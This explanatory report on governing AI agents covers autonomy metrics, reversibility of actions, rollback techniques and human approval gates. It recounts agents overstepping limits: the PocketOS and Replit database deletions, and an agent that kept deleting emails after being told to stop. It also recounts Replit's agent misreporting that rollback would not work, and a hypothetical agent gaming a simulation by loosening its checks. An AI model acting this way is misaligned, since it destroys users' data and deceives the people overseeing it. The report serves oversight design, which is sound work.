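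A test of this method covered ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents. Much of the scoring consists of looking up settings, such as the one that controls human input. With "always", the agent asks a person after every step, with "terminate", it continues until someone tells it to stop, and with "never", it doesn't wait for anyone. Eight of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for actions, and seven got it for human input.

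Three researchers scored each application. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human input, but only 0.30 for actions. This is a serious weakness, because a regulator would care a great deal about what an agent can do. Developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so the AutoGen settings don't show everything an agent can do.

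The settings can also be misleading. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. The system then treats silence as no objection, even if the engineer has fallen asleep. In other designs, one agent talks to the user while many others work without any human input.

With this method, a regulator could enforce rules about configuration. It could forbid the "never" setting for any agent connected to pumps, require a sealed environment for running code, and check thousands of products cheaply before any of them did harm. It could also target frameworks such as AutoGen, since Cihon and colleagues found that most developers kept its default settings for human oversight, though one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines the agent's code to a protected container. But inspection can't show how an agent behaves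 once it is running or cover code the agent hasn't written yet. Feng and colleagues consider inspection useful as a preliminary check, which seems about right.

### The length of task an agent can finish

The best-known number in discussions of autonomy comes from METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, based on how long skilled people take to complete the same tasks. METR has agents attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve relates an agent's probability of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

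log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*

The fitted number *a* describes how good the agent is, and *b* describes how quickly it gets worse as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, so log *t* = *a*/*b*.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At that pace, that length grows about tenfold in a year.

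According to METR, the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Nor does it measure how long an agent can safely work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person a week might take an agent a day or two. A company could also leave a much weaker agent running for a year.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for an agent running a waterworks. METR publishes 80% horizons as well, but says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The horizon also averages over uneven performance. An agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

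Anyone who wanted to put a number of hours in a statute would face several further difficulties:

- **The estimates are imprecise.** Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator with a 24-hour threshold couldn't have told which side of it the model was on. METR's newer tasks are longer, which should help at that range.
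- **Equal multiples aren't equal steps.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.
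- **The tasks are unusually tidy.** They are mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.
- **Judgement lags behind.** METR's update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

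A regulator could still use time horizons as a trigger, by requiring developers to run extra safety tests on any model above a certain horizon. It could set the threshold with a wide margin for error and update it often. This rule would have all the weaknesses of other rules on models, and it wouldn't limit what an agent does at a pumping station. If the concern is how long an agent runs unsupervised, a clock is enough to measure that time, so a regulator can limit it directly.

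### The older objection to numbered levels

The US military argued about levels of autonomy long before language models could use tools. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force advising the Pentagon, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and recommended abandoning them. The task force thought the military was using too little autonomy and that the levels were getting in the way of good design.

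The task force's main complaint was that levels focus attention on the computer, when the results depend on how the computer and its human supervisor work together. Levels also imply that a system can stay at one level for a whole mission, but some functions need a person while the computer handles others, so a system can be at several levels at once. The task force wanted designers to decide explicitly which functions go to the person and which to the computer, and to let that division change between phases of a mission.

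The reservoir agent has this problem. Within one task, it might forecast demand without telling anyone (observer level), wait for a signature before starting the standby pump (approver level), and ask the engineer which district should get water first (consultant level). A regulator who classifies it by its most autonomous function would put it at the top level because of harmless forecasting, while one who uses its least autonomous function would let a developer lower the whole agent's level by adding one question. Cihon and colleagues found a real case of this problem in Dream Team, a software development tool in which one agent involves a person but the agents that carry out the work don't.

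Autonomy levels can also separate agents that carry much the same risk. Suppose one version of the reservoir agent starts its plan at midnight, and another first sends the engineer a message with an "approve" button. If the engineer presses the button without reading the plan, both versions send the same commands to the same pumps, yet the first is at the observer level and the second at the approver level. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about company safety frameworks that test whether an agent can earn money on its own. An agent that fails alone but succeeds after one simple approval carries much the same risk as one that needs none. Approval reduces the risk only if the engineer has the information and time to reject the plan.

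### Why the levels for cars survived

Despite these objections, numbered levels are well established in the law on self-driving cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, it can bring itself to a safe stop without help, but it drives itself only in certain conditions.

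SAE's scheme avoids several of the problems above. A level applies to a feature, not to the car, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. The levels aren't a ranking, and SAE says that Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 3. Except at the two extremes, a level means little without the feature's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is built for. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades, but that is much easier than driving at Level 3 on an open road in the rain.

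SAE International also doesn't try to measure levels, because it considers it impossible in practice to specify tests that would conclusively verify one. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the designers intended, so a Level 3 feature is still Level 3 if the person behind the wheel improperly falls asleep. This is sensible for a shared vocabulary, but a regulator that relied on it alone would be trusting the manufacturer's description of its own product.

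California combines the level of automation with other requirements. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses Levels 3 to 5 to define which vehicles its rules cover. The level also affects which data the manufacturer must report, such as failures of the driving system at Level 3 and vehicles that get stuck at Levels 4 and 5. To deploy a vehicle, the manufacturer must also state the operational design domain and certify that the vehicle is designed to be incapable of driving itself outside it. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. For most vehicles other than heavy trucks, it must also have completed at least 50,000 test miles across that domain.

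AI agents are harder to classify than cars because driving is one task with fairly stable controls, whereas a developer can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon. Still, the same two-part system could work for agents, with levels determining who must apply and a much more specific description determining what the agent may do.

### What a usable limit must name

In the reservoir example, such a description might limit the agent's task to refilling one reservoir. Its tools would let it read tank levels, pressures and electricity prices and change the settings of four named pumps, but not run code. Its setting would be the pumping station's own network, with no internet connection, and it could operate only while all four pumps were in working order. Its access would last from ten at night until six in the morning. An engineer would have to sign off before the standby pump started or the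 agent let the reservoir fall below 40% full.

The company can enforce most of this through the systems the agent has to use. The network can block internet access, the agent's credentials can expire at six, and the controller can reject commands for any other pump. The task is the hardest part to enforce, because the controller receives the same command to start a pump whatever the agent's purpose. The company has to approximate the task with limits on tools and settings, and an agent pursuing some other purpose could still do damage within those limits.

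The 40% rule also needs care, because if the agent's own forecast determines whether the reservoir will fall that far, the agent in effect decides when it needs permission. The six cyber agencies advise against this. A rule based on a water-level sensor that the agent can't alter would be cruder but safer.

The limit must also cover what happens when the engineer doesn't answer. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe condition on its own, for example by pulling onto the shoulder. Similarly, the reservoir agent might return to the fixed pumping schedule the company used before it had the agent. The software should treat silence as a refusal, and the company should check that it does, because AutoGen's "always" setting may not.

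A description this detailed covers only one job at one station, so a company with 40 stations would have to write and maintain many of them. A legislature can't do that work, and numbered levels remain attractive partly because lawmakers only have to write "Level 4" once. California puts the categories in its rules and requires the manufacturer to supply the specifics for the department to approve. A similar rule for agents could require every application to name the task, tools, setting, duration and points where a person must act, and leave the water company to fill in the specifics.

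## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The water company still has to choose where a person must act, and the usual advice is to put those points before actions that nobody can undo. The six cyber agencies and Singapore's IMDA tell operators to consider reversibility. But the company can't build that advice into a gate until someone has decided what counts as undone.

The strictest definition of a reversible action comes from mathematics. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, calls an action *a* reversible if there is a second action *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ is the same as doing nothing. Few actions in business meet this definition. For example, a refund returns the customer's money, but it leaves two entries on the bank statement and perhaps a fee.

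For a gate, it is more useful to measure three quantities:

- **Extent** is how much of the earlier state comes back.
- **Cost** is the money, labour and later work that someone gives up to restore it.
- **Time** is how long the restoration takes, and how long the chance to restore lasts.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer database, and an engineer can restore last night's backup in six hours, losing one morning's changes. That is probably good enough for a newsletter but unacceptable for an ambulance service. Whether an action counts as reversible therefore depends on limits for all three quantities, which the operator has to set before anything goes wrong.

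*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An agent that removes its own access to a folder fails the second condition, even if it saved a full copy of the folder first.

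### Undoing the consequences

Backups can restore a deleted file, but they can't satisfy the third condition. Once an agent has leaked a file, it can't make the file secret again, even by withdrawing the message a minute later. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat a message to outsiders as irreversible whether or not the software has a delete button.

An action can also become impossible to undo once outsiders respond to it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it. By then the supplier has acted on the offer, perhaps by turning away another customer. The company's records show a clean cancellation, but the agent cannot reverse the supplier's decision. Trofimov and Novikov call this "phantom compensation" and conclude that the only enforceable remedy is to control whether and when outsiders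 see the action.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not necessarily undo its actions. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes the agent's memory, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which software can restore only in part. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns both the agent and its working environment to a saved checkpoint. This can restore files inside the environment, but it cannot unsend an email that has left it.

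### A classification of actions

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a default rule for each:

- **No effect.** The agent may act freely.
- **Restorable.** The agent may act, then notify someone.
- **Compensable.** A known further action gets to an acceptable state at a limited cost. The agent must ask first or stay within an approved budget.
- **Hard to recover.** Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The agent must ask every time.
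- **Irreversible.** The agent may never act on its own authority, though a person can authorise the action.

A call that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as irreversible. The table below gives examples for the classes of action that change something, with the last two classes combined.

| | Restorable | Compensable | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Editing a file that has a saved earlier version | Posting a wrong entry in the accounts, then a correcting entry | Deleting the only copy, or leaking it |
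| Messages | Changing a draft | Sending staff the wrong meeting time, then a correction | Emailing a customer's medical details to a stranger |
| Payments | Preparing a transfer that the bank has not yet released | Booking a hotel that charges a cancellation fee | Paying a fraudster who has withdrawn the money |
| Software | Changing code in a private branch | Releasing a faulty version, then reinstalling the old one | Publishing a password that someone has copied |
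| Physical equipment | Changing a pump's schedule before it takes effect | Draining too much water, then refilling the tank at extra cost | Running a pump dry until it burns out |

The table's classification of physical equipment is fairly lenient. Waghmare and Sufi put every change of physical state in the hard-to-recover class. That seems the safer default, since a tank that is easy to refill in a wet month may be impossible to refill in a drought.

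Filling in such a table for real tools is hard. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and found that 333 had no lasting effect. Of the 203 that did, they classed 115, or 57%, as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample with an AI model's suggestions and rated 148 tools. Only 75 ratings matched the original ones, and 67 were stricter. The sample included all 31 tools originally classed as restorable, but Sufi gave that rating to only two. Because Sufi was the only reviewer and co-wrote the paper, the review doesn't show which ratings are right. But the disagreement matters most for the restorable class, because an agent can use those tools to change things without asking.

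The disagreement arises partly because the same action can be reversible in one setting but not in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and all three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. The rule "closing a tab is reversible" would have been correct in only two of those six cases.

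Tool makers could supply the missing details, but the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, gives them few ways to do so. It has labels for whether a tool is read-only or destructive. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools and found these labels in wide use, but the labels can't fully express the information a gate needs, such as whether one action can compensate for another.

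A gate can also use a score instead of classes. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) have a person write down which actions reverse which others, and how completely. Before each change, their software looks for a sequence of undo steps, scores it from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and blocks the change if the score is below 0.80. They tested this with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms customer service. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. Four of the weaker agents did better on airline tasks, but the strongest agent's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, presumably because the gate blocked changes it was right to make. This suggests that blocking every change without a good undo can make a competent agent worse at its tasks. The gate may still have been worth having, because task scores don't measure harm prevented.

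### How engineers make actions reversible

The alternative to blocking an action is to change the system so that someone can undo it. Five techniques are common:

- **Dry runs.** The system reports what a command would do, such as which records it would delete, without doing it. The report can be out of date by the time the real command runs.
- **Staged changes.** Changes collect in a draft, and someone reviews the differences before applying them.
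- **Snapshots.** The system saves a copy of its state at a given moment. Replit, a platform where people build software with an AI agent, includes database contents in its checkpoints. The database company Neon, which supplies those databases, typically keeps up to seven days of history.
- **Delayed execution.** The system accepts a command but waits before carrying it out, so that someone can cancel it.
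- **Compensating transactions.** The programmer pairs each step of a long job with another step that offsets it, such as a cancellation for a booking. If the job fails halfway, the system runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. Database researchers have used this method, called a saga, since 1987.

The choice among them depends mainly on whether the effect stays inside the operator's systems. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, allows rollback for local changes but requires effects that outsiders can see to be delayed, audited or compensated. Rollback is still rare in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found a rollback mechanism in only 27, and the rarest kind was the one that undoes a payment or a deletion.

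*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with delay. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The software makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until all three have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which something went wrong and the message should not have gone out. Atomix let none of the messages out. Compensation alone let out 400, because a sent email can't be taken back, and restoring from checkpoints let out 200, because the restarted agent sent them again. Two older methods also let none out, but needed more custom code for each tool. Delay works well only if someone has classified the action correctly. When the researchers deliberately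 gave the message the wrong class, Atomix let out 300.

Some actions also can't wait. As Trofimov and Novikov point out, an agent negotiating a price has to make an offer to learn how the other side will respond. And if a job ends with two irreversible actions, the first may go through and the second fail, and no software on the agent's side can guarantee that both succeed.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside services should therefore change too, by treating an agent's request as tentative until the agent confirms it or offering a way to compensate for it. That would make many more actions reversible, but it depends on companies that the operator doesn't control.

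Recovery can cause new damage if the agent doesn't know what happened. Suppose a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that tries again pays twice. If the payment never went through, an agent that requests a refund makes a different error. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,880 pairs of trials in *UndoBench*, with a lost confirmation in one trial of each pair. The agents succeeded in 84% of the normal trials. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle, and simply retrying produced duplicates in 53% of trials.

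The standard fix is to attach a unique key to each request, so that the server recognises a repeat and ignores it. In a subscription renewal task, this raised recovery from 40% to 100%. The key made no difference on many other tasks, because the server didn't check it. The main experiment used two small open-weight models far behind current ones, though Sah and colleagues saw the same gap between normal work and recovery in commercial models. A better model can't solve the problem by itself, because the missing information is on the server.

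### A production database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with credentials. It tried to fix this on its own by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file to send the command to PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested.

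The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. After more than 30 hours, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

Railway had restored the database by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The deletion was therefore reversible in how much data came back but not in how quickly, at least for a firm with customers at the counter on Saturday morning. Restoring the data also couldn't undo the day of emergency work that the deletion had caused.

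The same deletion would have been easy to undo if the agent had made it through Railway's website, which held deletions for 48 hours. The agent instead used Railway's interface for software (its API), which carried out deletions immediately. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the command also made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API so that, in the words of its release notes, an "overeager agent" can't wipe out data with one request (Railway, 2026). A classification therefore has to cover the route an agent takes as well as the action.

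An earlier case shows why a gate shouldn't rely on the agent's own assessment of what is recoverable. In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite an instruction to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data manually. Replit's guide already stated that rollbacks cover database changes, according to the technology news site The Stack. Replit's chief executive promised automatic separation of test and live databases, which would have prevented the deletion regardless of the agent's assessment.

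In July 2026, however, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work. An operator can't know whether its data is recoverable until someone has tried a full restore, which is a good reason to rehearse one before giving an agent access.

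### The arithmetic of an imperfect detector

Many tools do only one thing, so an operator can classify them in advance. But a tool that runs any code the agent writes might list files in one call and delete them in the next. For such tools, the operator needs a detector to classify each call, and any detector makes mistakes.

Anthropic has estimated that 0.8% of actions taken by agents using its models are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes 80 irreversible ones. A detector that catches 95% of these stops 76 and misses 4. If it also flags 2% of the other 9,920 actions, it raises about 198 false alarms. About 72% of its roughly 274 daily flags are then false alarms, even though it classifies about 98% of all actions correctly.

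In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are irreversible, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other actions that it flags by mistake, then:

needless share of flags = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]

Because *p* is so small, *f* has a large effect. An operator can usually make a detector stricter or more lenient, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. The second and third rows below illustrate this trade-off with invented error rates.

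| Irreversible actions caught | Other actions flagged | Missed per day | Flags per day | Needless flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 4 | 274 | 72% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.8 | 1,071 | 93% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 16 | 84 | 24% |

Four misses a day is about 1,460 a year. If the misses are independent, only about one day in 60 will pass without one. Most may be trivial, but the calculation counts a harmless email the same as a deleted database. It also assumes the detector is equally good at every kind of action. This is optimistic if someone is attacking the agent, because an attacker will look for the kinds the detector misses.

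The 2% may be optimistic too. Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, and it would have required approval for 1,904 of the agents' 8,761 tool calls, or about 22%. Some of those requests would have been justified, since the gate also covers compensable actions and many tasks involved changing bookings. Still, the result suggests that a cautious gate may interrupt often.

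### When reversible steps add up

Even a perfect detector could miss an irreversible result if it looked at one action at a time. Undoing a real action falls short of an exact reversal in extent, cost or time, and small shortfalls can add up over many actions. This couldn't happen if every step were reversible in the strict mathematical sense, because running the exact inverses in reverse order would always lead back to the start.

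If each undo step works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that 100 of them all work is only 37%. Kang and colleagues' score doesn't reflect this because it depends on the weakest step: 100 steps that each score 0.9 still score 0.9 together and pass the gate. Repair time also adds up. If an agent corrupts 10,000 customer addresses and a clerk can correct one per minute, the repair takes about 167 hours. The reservoir agent could lower the water by 1% and pump it back within the hour, but after 60 such reductions the town might run out of water before the pumps could refill the reservoir.

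One step can also remove the protection that another depends on. An agent might delete old backups to save space, which is safe while the live database exists, and then delete a table from that database, which would have been safe only with the backups in place. A check that rated both steps in advance would approve both. The gate therefore has to check each step against the state of the system at that moment. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme partly does this by treating a change as restorable from a backup only if the operator's software confirms, just before the change, that the backup exists.

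Other people's work also makes an agent's actions harder to undo. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit another paragraph, and then restored the original file. This erased the other person's work every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, and when both edits were on the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents are at work, undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with all the others. More work also comes to depend on an agent's mistake the longer it goes unnoticed.

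Time windows are the simplest response. A 48-hour delay on deletions would have protected PocketOS, because Crane noticed at once. But a window helps only if it is longer than the time people need to notice the error and cancel the action. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so if the agent had deleted a table that nobody opened until Monday, the window would have closed on Sunday. Slow corruption is worse, because if an agent spoils a few records a day and the system keeps seven days of history, no clean copy remains by the time someone notices in the second week. A delay can also be dangerous when the action is urgent, such as closing a valve on a leaking pipe.

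Limits on cumulative change deal with the slow case better. An operator could cap how much an agent may change before a person checks its work, based on how much staff can repair. If clerks can correct 500 records a day and the company can tolerate two days of disruption, the agent should never have more than 1,000 unchecked changes. The cap has to cover all the company's agents together, or two agents could each stay under it but exceed it combined. The same approach suits water levels and, with some complications, payments.

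A cap on the number of changes an agent can make doesn't suit harm that nobody can count. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent told to rescue a failing physics simulation. The agent could get the simulation to finish by loosening an accuracy setting or dropping a diagnostic check. Anyone could change the settings back, but by then scientists might have relied on the results. A cap wouldn't prevent this, since a single change could be enough.

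Leaks are another case, since an agent that has read a secret file can pass it on just by visiting a web page. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's gate treats any call that could carry data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They checked this rule on 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. It would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a gate that asked before every change, and added only nine requests across the 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra catches came from treating web visits as a way for data to escape. The rule protects only against combinations of actions that someone has listed in advance.

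## Requiring human approval for high-impact actions

When a gate pauses an irreversible action, an approval step requires a person to decide whether it goes ahead. Suppose the water company's purchasing agent wants to pay $40,000 to a chemical supplier whose latest email gave new bank details. The email may be fraudulent, so the payment waits until a person approves or rejects it.

### How an approval step works

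The company first has to decide which actions need approval, and it should build that decision into the payment system, not the agent's prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's emails despite being told to "confirm before acting", and continued when the researcher told it to stop.

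*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers, much like Waghmare and Sufi's default rules: the agent acts freely, acts and then notifies the user, or waits for approval. The guide also suggests that software could learn the thresholds between the tiers from the user's behaviour. That seems unwise for sensitive systems, because a user who approves everything out of habit would train the software to stop requesting approval.

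Next, the company has to choose what the reviewer sees. Many approval prompts show a command but not its effect. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Even an accurate description of the action may leave out what makes it wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of an agent that may send an auditor summary totals only. It builds a report from the raw invoices, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so only the history of the file reveals the problem. They recommend four things, which in the supplier example would mean:

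- quoting the company's original instruction word for word
- showing the exact amount and account, as recorded by trusted software and not as described by the agent
- stating the combined effect in one sentence, such as "This pays $40,000 to an account that first appeared in an email this morning"
- linking each claim to the record behind it, and marking any gaps

The approval should cover only that payment, so the gate has to require new approval if the amount or account changes. The approval should also expire, since a payment that was correct on Friday may be a duplicate by Monday.

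How long the agent can wait depends on how much harm a delay would cause. A payment can usually wait overnight, but a pump may need the fallback schedule described earlier. In both cases, silence should count as a refusal. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this by default in unattended runs, denying any call that needs approval unless the operator has set a rule that allows it.

Someone must also be accountable for the decision, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends leaving it to a named person. Holding that person accountable is fair only if they are free to refuse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want reviewers who understand the work, don't benefit from approving it and have no productivity targets that penalize careful checking. For example, a purchasing manager who earns a bonus for fast orders would be a poor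 choice to approve purchases.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Developers can't see much of what their customers do with agents, so it's hard to measure how closely people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which thousands of customers use, and data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. Claude classified the data and rated each sampled call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10.

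On the public interface, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. About 73% of calls appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Most actions were low-risk, but the riskier groups included moving containers of metallic sodium in laboratories and retrieving patients' medical records.

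Human involvement "in some way" includes much more than approval. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

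This is plausible, but the data fit other explanations too. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may only have been changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions are useful supervision, but they give little evidence of whether people would catch a dangerous action. Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

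The study has several other limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges:

- **One provider.** Agents that use other companies' models may behave differently, and so may their users.
- **Mostly software work.** Nearly half the calls on the public interface were for software engineering, and Claude Code is overwhelmingly a programming tool. Code is relatively easy to test, whereas checking an agent's work in medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it.
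- **Actions seen in isolation.** On the public interface, Anthropic can't link calls into sessions, see a customer's own later review or tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated.
- **Uneven sampling.** Agents that make many calls count for more than agents that need few.

The data also end in early 2026. The biggest gap for anyone designing an approval gate is that the study doesn't measure how often human involvement prevents harm, only how often it occurs.

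### Whether reviewers catch errors

Researchers worried about this long before AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues recount that Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its human supervisor gets, so the supervisor is least prepared when most needed. Later research described automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

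Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97%. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Experiments that plant bad requests are more informative. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests using one of four displays. Yan had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day that took about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. In *Looks Fine to Me*,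 Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects.

| Experiment | What people had to catch | Share they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine prompts | 86% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in code that passed basic checks | 61% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Forbidden actions, which made up half of all requests | 55% |
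| Yan, approving every action | Actions beyond the assigned task | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues, assembled evidence | Forbidden actions, which made up half of all requests | 24% |

The tasks and participants differ too much for a strict ranking. Anthropic was also promoting an automated replacement for these prompts, and its testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. The best result comes from an experiment in which half the requests were bad. Bad requests would be much rarer at a waterworks, so reviewers there would probably miss more of them.

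Giving reviewers better information seems to help. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, showing people a full log of the agent's earlier steps cut the share of forbidden actions they approved from 55% to 33%. Using the same facts to state the action's consequence lowered it to 24%, though with only 20 people per display, this further drop could be chance. Reviewers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%.

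Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. They caught half the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest alertness fades quickly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display on 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

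Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, and 43% among those who didn't. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more of this habit than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they give little evidence that people will take more care when lives are at stake.

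### The reviewer's workload

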